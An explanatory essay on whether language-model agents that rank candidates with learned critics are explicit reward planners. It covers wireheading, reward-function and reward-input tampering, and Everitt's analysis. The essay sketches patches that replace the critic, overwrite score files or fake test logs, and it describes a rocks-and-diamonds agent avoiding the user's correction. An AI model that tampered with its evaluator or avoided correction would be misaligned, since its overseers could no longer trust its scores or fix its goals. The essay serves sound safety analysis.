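# Whether language-model agents that rank their actions with a reward model are explicit reward planners

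## How agents use critics to choose actions, and why this raises a question about wireheading

A language-model agent carries out a task over many steps by repeatedly calling a large language model. The model writes an action as text, such as a command to run or an edit to a file, and the agent executes it and returns the result to the model as text. Some agents execute the first action the model writes. Others collect several candidate actions, score each one with a second learned model, and execute the highest-scoring one.

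An agent that ranks its candidates like this closely resembles a planner that searches for whatever will bring it the most reward, which AI theorists have worried about for years. Such a planner has a reason to interfere with how its reward is measured instead of doing the work the reward is meant to track. This interference is usually called *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through wires into their own brains. Whether the worry applies to an agent made of a language model and a scoring model depends a good deal on what those parts are and how they are combined.

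### Policy, scaffold and critic

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, a *policy* takes in a situation and outputs a probability for every available action. Language models fit this description. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li et al., 2026) formally defines the situation as the task and everything that has happened so far, and an action as a string of tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time. Because the model samples each token from a probability distribution, two runs on the same task usually differ, so it is easy to collect many candidates. A model that generates candidates is the *proposer*, and its distribution over actions before any ranking is the *base policy*, or prior.

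The *scaffold* is the program around the language model. It calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and determines which of its outputs take effect. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) surveys 242 studies of systems that repair software and describes these systems as a model plus a scaffold. In some of them the scaffold fixes the order of the steps in advance, while in others the model's output determines what happens next. The survey divides the work into five phases, one of which is choosing among finished patches. A scaffold is mostly ordinary code, so a programmer can point to the line that compares the scores and keeps the highest, whereas no such step is as easy to see in a language model's weights.

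A *critic* is any learned model whose score the scaffold uses to rank candidates. Some critics are specially trained, and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sorts these by what they predict and what data they learn from. Others, called prompted judges, are general language models given grading instructions.

| Critic | Takes in | Puts out | Learns from |
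|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A task and a complete answer | One number for the quality of the whole answer | Pairs of answers, with a record of which one a judge preferred |
| Outcome reward model | A task and an answer | At each token, the probability that the answer ends up correct | Answers with a label of right or wrong |
| Process reward model | A task and a partial solution | A score for each reasoning step | Labels on the individual steps |
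| Value model | The current state | The reward to expect from that point on | The results of many runs |
| Prompted judge | A task, one or more candidates and written criteria | A grade in text | Only the language model's general training |

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model of preference. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to task x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

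Training maximizes the probability of the recorded preferences by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, its predicted chance of being preferred is 88%, whatever the two scores are. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores rank answers to a task but don't measure how good they are on an absolute scale.

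Process reward models and value models are easy to confuse because both can score unfinished work. A process reward model estimates whether a step is correct, while a value model estimates how likely the path is to succeed. A correct but useless line of algebra should get a high score from a process reward model and a low one from a value model.

*SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes a value-model critic for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The critic learns to predict a target number for each action from the record of the run. The last action's target is 1 if the finished code passes all the unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) and 0 otherwise. Each earlier action's target is 0.99 times the next action's target, so an action 50 steps before the end of a successful run has a target of about 0.6.

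Kwok and colleagues use typical instructions for a prompted judge. They give it a task, two recorded runs and some criteria, and ask it to rate each run's correctness from 1 to 20. Ordinarily the score is the number that the judge writes, but this is coarse, and they report a tie rate of 27% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Their own method averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each. If a judge puts 60% on 15 and 40% on 16, the score is 15.4.

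### Four ways to search with a critic

The simplest way to use a critic is *best-of-N*, in which the agent samples N complete candidates from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

```
best_of_N(task, N):
    for i = 1 to N:
        candidate[i] = sample from proposer(task)
        score[i]     = critic(task, candidate[i])
    return the candidate with the highest score
```

A model that fails a task on most attempts will often succeed on one of them, so drawing more candidates raises the chance that at least one is good. But *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gain depends on selecting the right candidate.

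To resolve a bug report, a coding agent's scaffold might run the proposer 16 times from the same starting point. Each run produces a patch, a set of edits to the code. A learned critic scores the 16 patches, and the scaffold submits only the one with the highest score.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, did this for the 500 real software issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Their critic was a prompted judge with a checklist. A separate agent first explored the code and wrote the criteria, giving each a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). The judge then marked each criterion 0 or 1, and the patch's score was the weighted share of criteria it met. For example, if there are three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1, a patch that meets the first two but fails the third scores 5/6, or about 0.83.

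Other systems combine the critic with automatic tests. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure behind two open coding agents, R2E-Gym and DeepSWE-Preview. A fine-tuned language model scores all the candidates, and the scaffold keeps the better half, runs tests on them, and uses the model's scores to choose among those that remain. Anthropic used a similar set-up for the "high compute" benchmark results it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It made several parallel attempts, removed patches that broke existing tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick the best of the rest. This raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 77.2% to 82.0%, but the set-up was not a feature of the product. A commercial example is version 2.2 of the code editor Cursor, from late 2025, in which a judge compares the solutions of several agents working in parallel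 and recommends one, but the user makes the final choice.

*Step-level beam search* uses the critic before the work is finished. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes the procedure for mathematics problems, where a step is roughly a line of the solution. The proposer writes K possible first steps and the critic scores them. The proposer then writes K/b continuations for each of the b best steps, which brings the total back to K.

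```
beam_search(task, K, b):
    paths = K first steps sampled from proposer(task)
    kept  = the b paths with the highest critic(task, path)
    while some kept path is unfinished and steps remain:
        paths = for each kept path, K/b samples that add one step
        kept  = the b paths with the highest critic(task, path)
    return kept
```

Beam search outputs b finished solutions, and a scaffold that needs only one can submit the highest-scoring. With K = 64 and b = 8, the search discards 56 partial solutions at every step, so it never finishes one that looks poor early on. A ten-step solution involves 640 scores, compared with 16 for best-of-16. Beam search needs a process reward model or a value model because the critic has to score partial solutions.

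Neither procedure requires a prediction of what an action will do. This hardly matters for a patch, because the scaffold can discard a bad one, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent. *Tree search with predicted outcomes* therefore adds a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what comes next from a state and an action. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a version that looks one step ahead, for agents in text-based simulations. The world model predicts the next observation for each distinct candidate action a. The system assembles a successor state ŝ(a) from that prediction and uses the critic's estimate of that state, V(ŝ(a)), as the score of a. If the world model predicts that the episode will end, the system uses the predicted result instead of the critic's estimate.

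An agent can look further ahead by applying the world model to its own predictions. The agent in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) imagines a whole trajectory for each candidate this way, then uses a prompt to score the predicted outcome from 0 to 10 by how well it meets the goal. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes shallow lookahead as computationally light but myopic, and notes that the number of futures grows exponentially in a deep search. With five candidates at every step, one step of lookahead means 5 futures and four steps mean 625. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) groups Monte Carlo tree search with beam search as methods that explore and prune incrementally. Monte Carlo tree search limits the computation by mostly exploring branches that have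 scored well so far.

In *evolutionary search*, the scaffold keeps a pool of scored candidates, puts some of the best into the proposer's prompt, asks for improved versions, scores those, and repeats. In the coding example, the highest-scoring of the 16 patches would go into the prompt for the next 16. Ten rounds produce 160 patches, as many as best-of-160. But because the later prompts include earlier winners, the proposer can write patches that would have been very unlikely from the bug report alone. Feedback can also take other forms. For example, Sun and colleagues' verifier can return failed checks and counterexamples to an agent while it is still working.

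### Planning with a model and acting from habit

One of the two classic ways to choose an action in reinforcement learning is *model-based* planning. The planner has a world model, which, according to *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), traditionally learns from observed transitions to predict future states and rewards. At each decision, the planner uses the world model to predict the result of each option, evaluates those results and takes the option with the best one. An *explicit reward planner* is a system of this type. It scores the predicted outcomes when deciding and picks the option whose outcome scores highest. Because the score is an input to the decision, replacing the evaluator may change the planner's very next action without any retraining.

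A *model-free* policy skips all this and goes straight from the situation to an action. Reward shaped the policy earlier, during training, by making some actions more probable and others less. (Whether such training also makes reward the system's aim is disputed.) After training, deleting the reward function would not change how the policy behaves. A language model trained with reinforcement learning acts this way when it simply writes its next action, even if the text it writes contains a plan.

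A scaffold with a critic combines a model-free policy with an element of planning. The policy writes the 16 patches, and the scaffold chooses among them using the critic's scores at decision time. Replacing the critic could therefore change which of the 16 the scaffold submits. However, the critic scores only the patch itself, without a forecast of what will happen after it is applied. Tree search with a world model is closer to the textbook planner because it scores predicted states.

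### The argument about wireheading

The case for concern has three steps:

1. A system that picks whichever outcome its evaluator scores highest favours outcomes that corrupt or fool the evaluator.
2. The scaffold picks the action that its critic scores highest.
3. So the scaffold favours actions that corrupt or fool its critic.

Step 1 comes from the theory of reward-maximizing planners. Suppose the best score a planner can reach by doing its task is 0.9, while some other outcome leaves the evaluator broken and stuck at 1.0. The planner compares only the two scores, so it chooses the outcome with the broken evaluator. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) extends the problem to language models that grade themselves. It starts from an agent that earns reward for its summaries and can raise that reward by writing better summaries or by inflating its grades.

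*Reward-function tampering*, the main sense of wireheading, corrupts an evaluator by changing the mechanism that computes the reward. *Reward-input tampering* leaves the mechanism intact but corrupts the information it receives. An example is a "delusion box", an imaginary device that shows an agent pleasing observations in place of the real world. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lists wireheading and delusion boxes among the reasons people give for calling reinforcement learning inherently unsafe. Fooling an evaluator requires no tampering, only an outcome that scores better than it deserves.

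In the coding example, a patch might contain code that overwrites the file where the scaffold keeps its scores, if the agent's permissions allow it. It might include a comment claiming that every test passes. Or it might be wrong in a way that the critic tends to miss. People who build critics already take some of these problems seriously. Raghavendra and colleagues showed their judge only the issue, the checklist and the final patch, partly to reduce what they call "verifier hacking", because earlier work had found that an agent's written reasoning could unduly sway the verdict. Sun and colleagues list known weaknesses of critics that score recorded runs, including sensitivity to presentation, candidate order and adversarial rewriting.

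Step 2 is close to a description of the code. The conclusion is weaker than it may sound because it concerns only ranking. If one of the 16 patches fools the critic and scores higher than the sound ones, the scaffold will submit it, but the argument doesn't show how often such a patch will be among the 16. The main reply is that this will seldom happen, because the scaffold searches only a small set of candidates and the base policy was already likely to write nearly all of them. On this view, the agent's behavior depends more on the habits the proposer learned in training than on the scaffold's rule of taking the top score.

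## What makes a system an explicit reward planner

The argument about wireheading is an argument about planners, so its force depends on how much planning a scaffold with a critic really does. "Planner" is a loose word, and people who disagree about whether some system is one often have different features in mind. Five tests help to keep these features apart:

1. *Consultation*: the system uses an evaluative score at the moment of decision, and not only during training.
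2. *Comparison*: it ranks two or more candidates by that score.
3. *Prediction*: the score applies to a predicted consequence of the candidate, and not just to the candidate itself.
4. *Replacement*: a different evaluator would change the system's behavior at once, without retraining.
5. *Search share*: most of the selection comes from the search, and not from the proposer that supplied the candidates.

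Consultation, comparison and prediction together restate the definition of an explicit reward planner. An experimenter can test replacement without looking inside the system. Search share indicates how much the other tests matter, since a system could pass all of them even if its proposer determined nearly everything it does.

If someone multiplies all of a critic's scores by −1, a language model that writes a single patch without a critic behaves as before. A best-of-16 scaffold immediately submits the patch that would previously have ranked last. That patch may still be decent, because the proposer wrote all 16 to fix the bug. A planner that searched every possible action would bring about the worst outcome it could reach. The scaffold and the exhaustive planner both pass the replacement test, but the new evaluator affects the planner far more.

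### Turner's argument about reward

Much of the dispute behind these tests goes back to a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner, "Reward is not the optimization target". Turner argued that reward in training strengthens whatever computations came just before it, and disputed the common assumption that a capable system trained with reward will end up aiming at reward.

In one of the essay's examples, a trainer presses a button each time an AI puts trash in a trash can. The AI's network is presumably processing the trash and the can at those moments, so the button press strengthens the computations that recognize trash and pick it up. The AI may later learn what the button does. But if training never reinforced a decision made *in order to* get the button pressed, Turner sees no particular reason for the AI to seize the button.

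The essay counts an agent as a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. This is a standard for behavior, and Turner says an agent could meet it without any search or internal representation of reward. Meeting it is therefore a separate question from passing the five tests. An AI that presses its own reward button out of blind habit would meet Turner's standard without planning. Another AI might predict the results of its options and rank them by how much trash ends up in the can. That AI plans, but it wouldn't meet the standard, because it would choose a clean room over a pressed reward button.

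In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay addressed model-free policy gradient algorithms, such as PPO and REINFORCE. These algorithms directly adjust a policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and they are commonly used to train language models. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a LessWrong discussion, started from the question of how much is left out by restricting the essay to these algorithms. Turner answers that the note limited what the essay had analyzed, and that the essay's lesson still applies to many systems that plan.

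Turner grants one clear exception, which is that a system optimizes reward if most of its optimization comes from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion. The example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and Turner considers even its computable approximations a bad use of computing power. The search-share test comes from the word "most" in this exception.

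### The two-armed bandit

The pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks the essay is wrong even about the algorithms it covers, because model-free training can produce a policy that plans. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* uses the example of a two-armed bandit, a slot machine whose left lever gives a reward of 1 and whose right lever gives 0.

A simple network that receives no input and only outputs a choice of lever can be trained with REINFORCE until it always picks the left one. If training then stops and someone swaps the levers, the network keeps picking the left one forever and gets no reward. Resuming training would eventually fix this, but only after undoing what the network learned before. Gwern agrees that reward isn't the optimization target of this network.

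Now suppose we use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and feed it the history of its rewards. We train it with the same algorithm, occasionally swapping the levers, and then freeze its weights. After the next swap, it picks the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then abruptly changes to the right one.

A little arithmetic shows where a number like five could come from. Let the payoffs be uncertain, so that the good lever pays 70% of the time and the bad one 30%, and put the initial probability that a swap has just happened at 2%. A failure on the left lever is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely after a swap as before one. Ignoring any further swaps, Bayes' rule gives

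odds of a swap after k failures in a row = (0.02 / 0.98) × (7/3)^k.

After four failures the odds are about 0.60, a probability of 38%, so the left lever still has the higher expected reward. After five, the odds are about 1.41, or 59%, so the right lever does. A network that behaves this way acts as a planner with a model of the swaps would, although nothing in REINFORCE refers to swaps or models.

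The example shows that a training algorithm that does not plan can still produce policies that do. Gwern compares such an algorithm to evolution, which has no foresight but produced people who have it. The example is weaker evidence that any particular trained network contains a planner. Whenever past rewards carry information about what to do next, the best policy has to depend on them, but the computation can be very simple. In a standard bandit problem with independent levers, an optimal player needs to remember only how often each lever has succeeded and failed.

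Gwern points out that once the recurrent network has solved the problem, a programmer could replace it with one line of code that repeats the last choice if recent rewards have been good and reverses it if they haven't. That line would also respond quickly when the rewards are swapped, but it doesn't predict or compare anything. A fast reaction to changed rewards therefore isn't enough to show that a system plans.

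Still, it is sensible to look for this reaction. Someone who hears that the cheese has moved can go straight to the new place, whereas a mouse acting from habit must find the old place empty several times before it stops going there. Gwern adds that if the recurrent network had an input showing which lever currently gives reward, it would learn in training to use that input and could then switch levers without failing first.

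### AlphaZero as a disputed case

Turner and Gwern disagree most sharply about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The program learns both from games against itself, where the only reward is for the outcome. During play, it explores a tree of possible continuations. At each point in the tree it follows the move with the highest value of

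Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) = c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has explored so far after move a, and u(a) is an exploration bonus. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant.

At first sight, the program seems to meet all five tests fairly well, since it uses values to compare moves and looks at positions that would follow. But the bonus also depends on the probability the learned policy gives each move, so the policy influences the search that is supposed to improve on it. If one move has a probability of 60%, another has 1%, and both have the same Q, the search tries the first move 59 times before the second one's bonus is as large.

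Turner therefore denies that AlphaZero as a whole optimizes its reward. Its search mostly evaluates positions with a learned network, which might have learned to track something that only correlated with winning during training, such as capturing pieces. AlphaZero also plays extremely well without search, so much of its skill must be in the network.

Gwern answers in *All of gwern's Comments + Replies* that tree search is asymptotically optimal. With enough expansion, the tree reaches the end of every line of play, and the true results replace the network's estimates and any errors in them. On this account, the network is only a cache of earlier search results that saves the program from repeating those searches. Gwern adds that such programs were known for giving up pieces or territory when ahead to make the win safer, and for taking big risks when behind, because the reward counted only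 winning and not the margin.

Those sacrifices are good evidence that the program isn't fixated on capturing pieces, but they don't show that the search is responsible for them. A network trained only on wins and losses could learn by itself that margins don't matter.

The convergence argument is correct but describes a search that no one can finish in Go or chess. Gwern has suggested, for example, that some adversarial attacks on Go programs may push the collapse of the program's position so many moves ahead that the network does not detect it. The network may then rate the relevant moves so low that the search never reaches the collapse. If so, the errors that most need correcting can be the ones that keep the search from exploring the moves that would reveal them.

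*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) studies the gap between strong and perfect play in two games small enough to check a program's moves against the truth. In Connect Four, the exact value of every position is available. Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces off a grid and the one left with the poisoned corner loses, has a mathematical theory of optimal play. A program that beats every human at such a game may still pick a losing move in a winning position. When it does, it is following its estimate rather than the actual reward.

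The replacement test shows why both camps can find support in AlphaZero. Suppose an engineer reverses the reward for finished games, so that losing counts as winning, but leaves the network unchanged. Near the end of a game, the search reaches finished positions and uses the reversed results, so AlphaZero starts playing to lose. In the opening, the search almost never reaches a finished position, so AlphaZero keeps playing to win. With a vastly larger search, it would play to lose from the first move. Whether AlphaZero optimizes reward therefore depends on the position and on how much it can search. Turner's claim fits the opening with a realistic amount of search, and Gwern's fits the limit as search grows. A scaffold always runs with a realistic amount of search, so Turner's emphasis seems more useful for scaffolds.

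Turner's standard doesn't help here because AlphaZero never faces a choice between the reward and the task. In a board game, the only way to get the reward is to win, and no legal move alters the code that records the result.

### Maximizing an estimate of the reward

Another answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* gives a dictionary-style definition of optimization as selecting the best element, by some criterion, from a set of alternatives. By this definition, best-of-N optimizes a reward model's score because it selects the highest-scoring output. This seems right, but the score is different from the reward.

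The same answer describes AlphaZero as optimizing a mixture of predicted and actual reward, and mistakenly says the actual reward comes from random games played out to the end. The original AlphaGo used such playouts, but AlphaZero doesn't. Its search uses the actual result only where it reaches the end of a game, and relies on a learned estimate everywhere else.

Write R for the reward that an option really leads to and V̂ for a learned estimate of it. A planner that maximizes reward picks the option with the highest expected R, while a planner that maximizes the estimate picks the one with the highest V̂. They make the same choice if the best option also has the top estimate. Otherwise they can come apart badly:

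| Patch | Real chance of passing the hidden tests | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The reward maximizer submits A, and the estimate maximizer submits C. The critic is nearly perfect on two of the three patches, but the scaffold's rule selects the one with the large error.

Even if the critic estimated the reward perfectly, the reward could still be the wrong one. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates that problem with King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn into gold and loses his food, his water and his daughter, even though the genie grants exactly what he asked for. In the coding example, a patch that passes the hidden tests without fixing the bug is a Midas problem, because the reward doesn't match what people wanted. A scaffold can have this problem as well as the one in Patch C, where the critic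 estimates the reward incorrectly.

The difference affects how far Gwern's argument extends. More search corrects AlphaZero's estimates because the rules of the game are exact and the tree ends in real results. A scaffold that uses only a learned critic has no real results to correct its scores. If it generates 16,000 candidate patches instead of 16, the same critic still ranks them all, so the search converges on whatever the critic scores highest, whether or not it is any good. Some coding agents partly address this by running real tests on the candidates, but this helps only with what the tests cover.

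When someone calls a scaffold a reward planner, the "reward" is the critic's score. Changing the reward that the critic learned to predict would not change the scaffold's choices until someone retrained or replaced the critic. If a scaffold has a planner's incentive to tamper, the obvious target is therefore the critic and its inputs.

### The tests applied to six systems

The table applies the tests to four kinds of system from the debate and, for comparison, to a critic that only gives advice and a person facing a decision.

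| System | Consults a score when deciding | Compares candidates by it | Scores a predicted consequence | New evaluator changes behavior at once | Most selection comes from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass of an RL-trained model | Not visibly | Not visibly | Not visibly | Usually not | No |
| Best-of-N | Yes | Yes | Often not | Yes, within the N candidates | Not for small N |
| Tree search with a world model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the tree | Depends on its size |
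| Exhaustive search on true reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critic that only gives advice in words | Yes | Not by a fixed rule | Sometimes | Only if the model follows the advice | No |
| Person choosing among three plans | Yes, roughly | Yes | Yes | Often | No |

Exhaustive search on the true reward is the only system in the table that meets every criterion without qualification. It is also the least realistic of them outside small games.

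A single pass of a trained model fails every external test. The entries read "not visibly" because the bandit example shows that training could in principle put a comparison of options inside the weights. A model can also write out several plans while reasoning and pick one, but there is still no separate evaluator to replace.

Best-of-N clearly consults a score and compares candidates by it. Whether it also predicts outcomes is harder to assess. A prompted judge that reads a patch and grades its quality doesn't predict any specific outcome, but the OpenHands critic predicts whether a run will succeed, even though it never simulates the steps that lead there. Two scaffolds with identical code could therefore get different results on the prediction test if their critics were trained differently.

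Anthropic's "high compute" results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 give a rough idea of search share. Selecting among parallel attempts added less than five percentage points to the model's benchmark score, so it achieved most of that score without selection. Selection can matter more on a single hard issue, where a proposer that usually fails may produce one good patch among 16, and success depends on selecting that patch.

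Computing power is the wrong measure of search share, although Turner has suggested that the key factor is probably the fraction of computation that comes from search at run time. Best-of-16 uses about 16 times as much computation to generate candidates as a single attempt does, all of it at run time, but most of that computation goes into sampling from the proposer's habits. Replacing one part at a time is more informative. A scaffold that picked at random among the 16 patches would usually still submit plausible code, whereas one that kept the critic but drew its 16 candidates from random strings of characters would submit gibberish.

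*Planning without Search* describes a method for tasks such as negotiation and persuasion in which a critic advises the language model. The critic, a learned value function, predicts how the task will unfold after a given action. The model receives assessments of several possible outcomes, good and bad, and considers them in its reasoning. This involves more prediction than typical best-of-N, but it lacks the second step of the wireheading argument, in which the scaffold mechanically picks the action with the highest score. The model could go ahead despite a bad forecast, so the outcome depends on its own dispositions.

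The person with three plans is clearly planning. Someone deciding between three job offers, for example, imagines life in each job and takes the one that seems best. If they learn that one employer is about to move to another city, they can change their mind immediately. Yet nearly all the selection happened earlier, when thousands of other careers never came up. A small search share evidently doesn't stop a choice from being planned, but it does limit how much of the person's conduct the planning explains.

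People also show that planning doesn't have to aim at reward. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target?* who has a background in cognitive neuroscience notes that people sacrifice themselves for others, and that most say they would refuse an "experience machine" that replaced their life with a perfectly rewarding simulation. The contributor nonetheless thinks that people do optimize for reward, but badly, by imagining a few salient outcomes and roughly averaging how rewarding each would be. The thought of a grieving family could then outweigh everything the machine offers. But people would also refuse if they simply cared about their families, so the refusal alone can't show which explanation is right. Similarly, passing all five tests wouldn't establish that a system aims to please its evaluator.

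A system can be more or less of a planner, because most of the properties the tests look for are matters of degree. A search can cover three candidates or three million, a forecast can reach one step ahead or fifty, and a new evaluator can change one choice in a hundred or all of them. Developers move a scaffold along these scales whenever they sample more candidates, add a world model or put the highest-scoring patches into the next prompt. An incentive that would dominate an exhaustive planner's choices may hardly affect a scaffold that ranks 16 ordinary patches, even though both pick the highest-scoring option.

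## Which incentives to corrupt the reward pass from planners to scaffolds

Reward-function tampering, reward-input tampering and fooling an evaluator can all give an agent a higher score than it deserves. People have used "wireheading" for more than one of these, but the three need different remedies and don't carry over equally well from planners to scaffolds.

| Problem | What goes wrong | In the coding example |
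|---|---|---|
| Reward-function tampering | The evaluator itself changes | A run edits the critic's files so that its own patch scores 1.0 |
| Reward-input tampering | The evaluator receives false information | A run writes a fake test log, which the critic takes as genuine |
| Misjudged input | An intact evaluator with accurate information makes a mistake | A patch fails in leap years, and the critic overlooks it |

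Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) give the main analysis of tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, and note that "wireheading" sometimes means changing the reward program or its output. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) use the word for corrupting the evidence or reward that comes from the environment, and explicitly exclude changes an agent makes to itself. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it means shortcutting the reward sensor. A proof that an agent won't wirehead in one of these senses may therefore not rule out wireheading in another.

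### Which reward function scores the future

Everitt and colleagues ask when tampering is an *instrumental goal*. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise the reward it observes. They look for such goals using diagrams in which arrows represent causal influence. If no chain of arrows runs from an action through the reward function to a reward the agent is maximizing, the agent can't increase that reward by changing the function. If there is such a chain, tampering might increase the reward, but the diagram alone can't show that it does.

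Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, Θ_t the reward function in force at that time, and m the last time step. At time k, a standard reinforcement learning agent picks the actions with the highest expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m).

Here, each future state gets its score from whatever reward function will be in force by then. An agent that plans with its *current* reward function maximizes a different sum:

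R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k).

The two agents' totals differ only in the subscripts on Θ. The standard agent can raise its total by changing Θ_{k+1} and its successors to give higher rewards. The other agent can't, because every term in its total uses Θ_k, which was in place before it acted. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, which are programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

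### Rocks and diamonds

The paper illustrates the difference with a small grid on which an agent pushes objects around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. At each time step the agent receives

(diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1. At the start they are the wrong way round, so the agent earns reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. Each parameter has a tile on the grid, and stepping on that tile flips its sign. Another tile stands for the user, and a visit there sets both parameters to their intended values. With one rock and one diamond to move, the possible rewards per step are:

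| In the goal area | Starting function | Intended function | Both parameters at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond only | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Rock only | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | +2 |

A standard agent's best plan is to set both parameters to +1 and then collect everything. This is an instance of the paper's Claim 1, that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. The word "may" is necessary because an agent gains nothing by tampering with a function that already gives every state the maximum reward.

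An agent that plans with its current function looks only at the "starting function" column. Flipping a parameter doesn't change any number in that column, so the agent gains nothing from a more generous function. But changing the function would still change what the agent does later, and the results depend on whether the agent takes this into account. Everitt and colleagues call an agent *TI-considering* if it does and *TI-ignoring* if it doesn't. TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency to pursue one thing now and another later.

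The TI-considering agent predicts that after visiting the user it would start pushing diamonds, which its current reward function scores at −1. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the parameters alone and gathers rocks. Claim 2 is that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. This prevents wireheading in the main sense, but also makes the agent avoid correction.

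The TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would go on pursuing rocks whatever happened to the parameters, so it assigns no positive or negative value to visiting the user. The user's tile is next to the agent's starting point, on the direct route to the objects, so the agent walks across it. This changes its reward function to the intended one, and at the next step it replans and goes for the diamond. Claim 3 is that agents of this kind have no instrumental goal to influence the reward function. They also have no reason to protect it. If a parameter tile lay on the shortest route to a rock, a TI-ignoring agent would walk over it regardless of the consequences. Which type is preferable depends, as Everitt and colleagues say, on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

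These results rest on assumptions about the reward function:

- It is *private*, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If outsiders could inspect it, an agent might gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It is *uninformative*, so that later versions reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise an agent might change the function to see how the user reacts.
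- It is *state-based*: the reward for a time step depends on the state of the world at that step, and not on which reward function is then in force.

Claim 2 needs all three conditions, but Claim 3 needs only privacy and the state-based condition, because a TI-ignoring agent plans as though it would never see the later reward functions.

### What the 16-patch agent inherits

A scaffold that scores its patches with the critic now loaded resembles a planner that uses its current reward function. Suppose that patch A simply fixes the bug, while patch B contains code that will replace the critic with one that always outputs 1.0 once someone applies the patch:

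| Patch | Score from the present critic | Score the critic will give once the patch is in place |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The scaffold compares 0.90 with 0.40 and submits A. To choose B for its effect on the critic, the scaffold would need the values in the right-hand column, which best-of-N doesn't compute. So it doesn't follow that a scaffold favours actions that corrupt its critic when the corruption takes effect after the scoring.

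Everitt's planners score the states they expect to reach, whereas a typical critic scores the patch itself. The scaffold doesn't look ahead, so it has even less incentive to tamper for the sake of later scores. It is also closer to the TI-ignoring agent than to the TI-considering one. If an engineer wants to replace the critic, best-of-N has no tendency to interfere, because the 16 scores don't reflect what the scaffold would choose next week under a new critic.

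The scaffold also has the weakness of the TI-ignoring agent. If the current critic failed to detect the extra code in patch B and scored it 0.95, the scaffold would submit the patch and lose its critic. The same could happen with an innocent patch that frees disk space by deleting a folder, if that folder contains the critic's weights. Neither case requires an incentive to tamper, because nothing else in the scaffold protects the critic when it fails to detect a problem.

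### Scaffold designs that restore the incentive

This protection depends on details that a developer could easily change without thinking about wireheading. For example, a developer might have the critic predict its own future score, either by asking a prompted judge, "How highly will you rate this project when it is finished?", or by training a value model to predict the critic's eventual rating. The score then estimates the right-hand column of the table, and patch B wins if the estimate is accurate.

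Everitt and colleagues (2016) define a *hedonistic* agent as one that values each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. They proved that switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal for this agent. With a discount factor of γ per step, the switch has a value of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. For γ = 0.99, that value is 100, compared with 90 for honest work that yields 0.9 at every step.

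In one example, a chess program submits its moves as text, and a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent would submit that command, but an agent that judges the future by its present utility function would not if it foresees that it would no longer try to win after the change.

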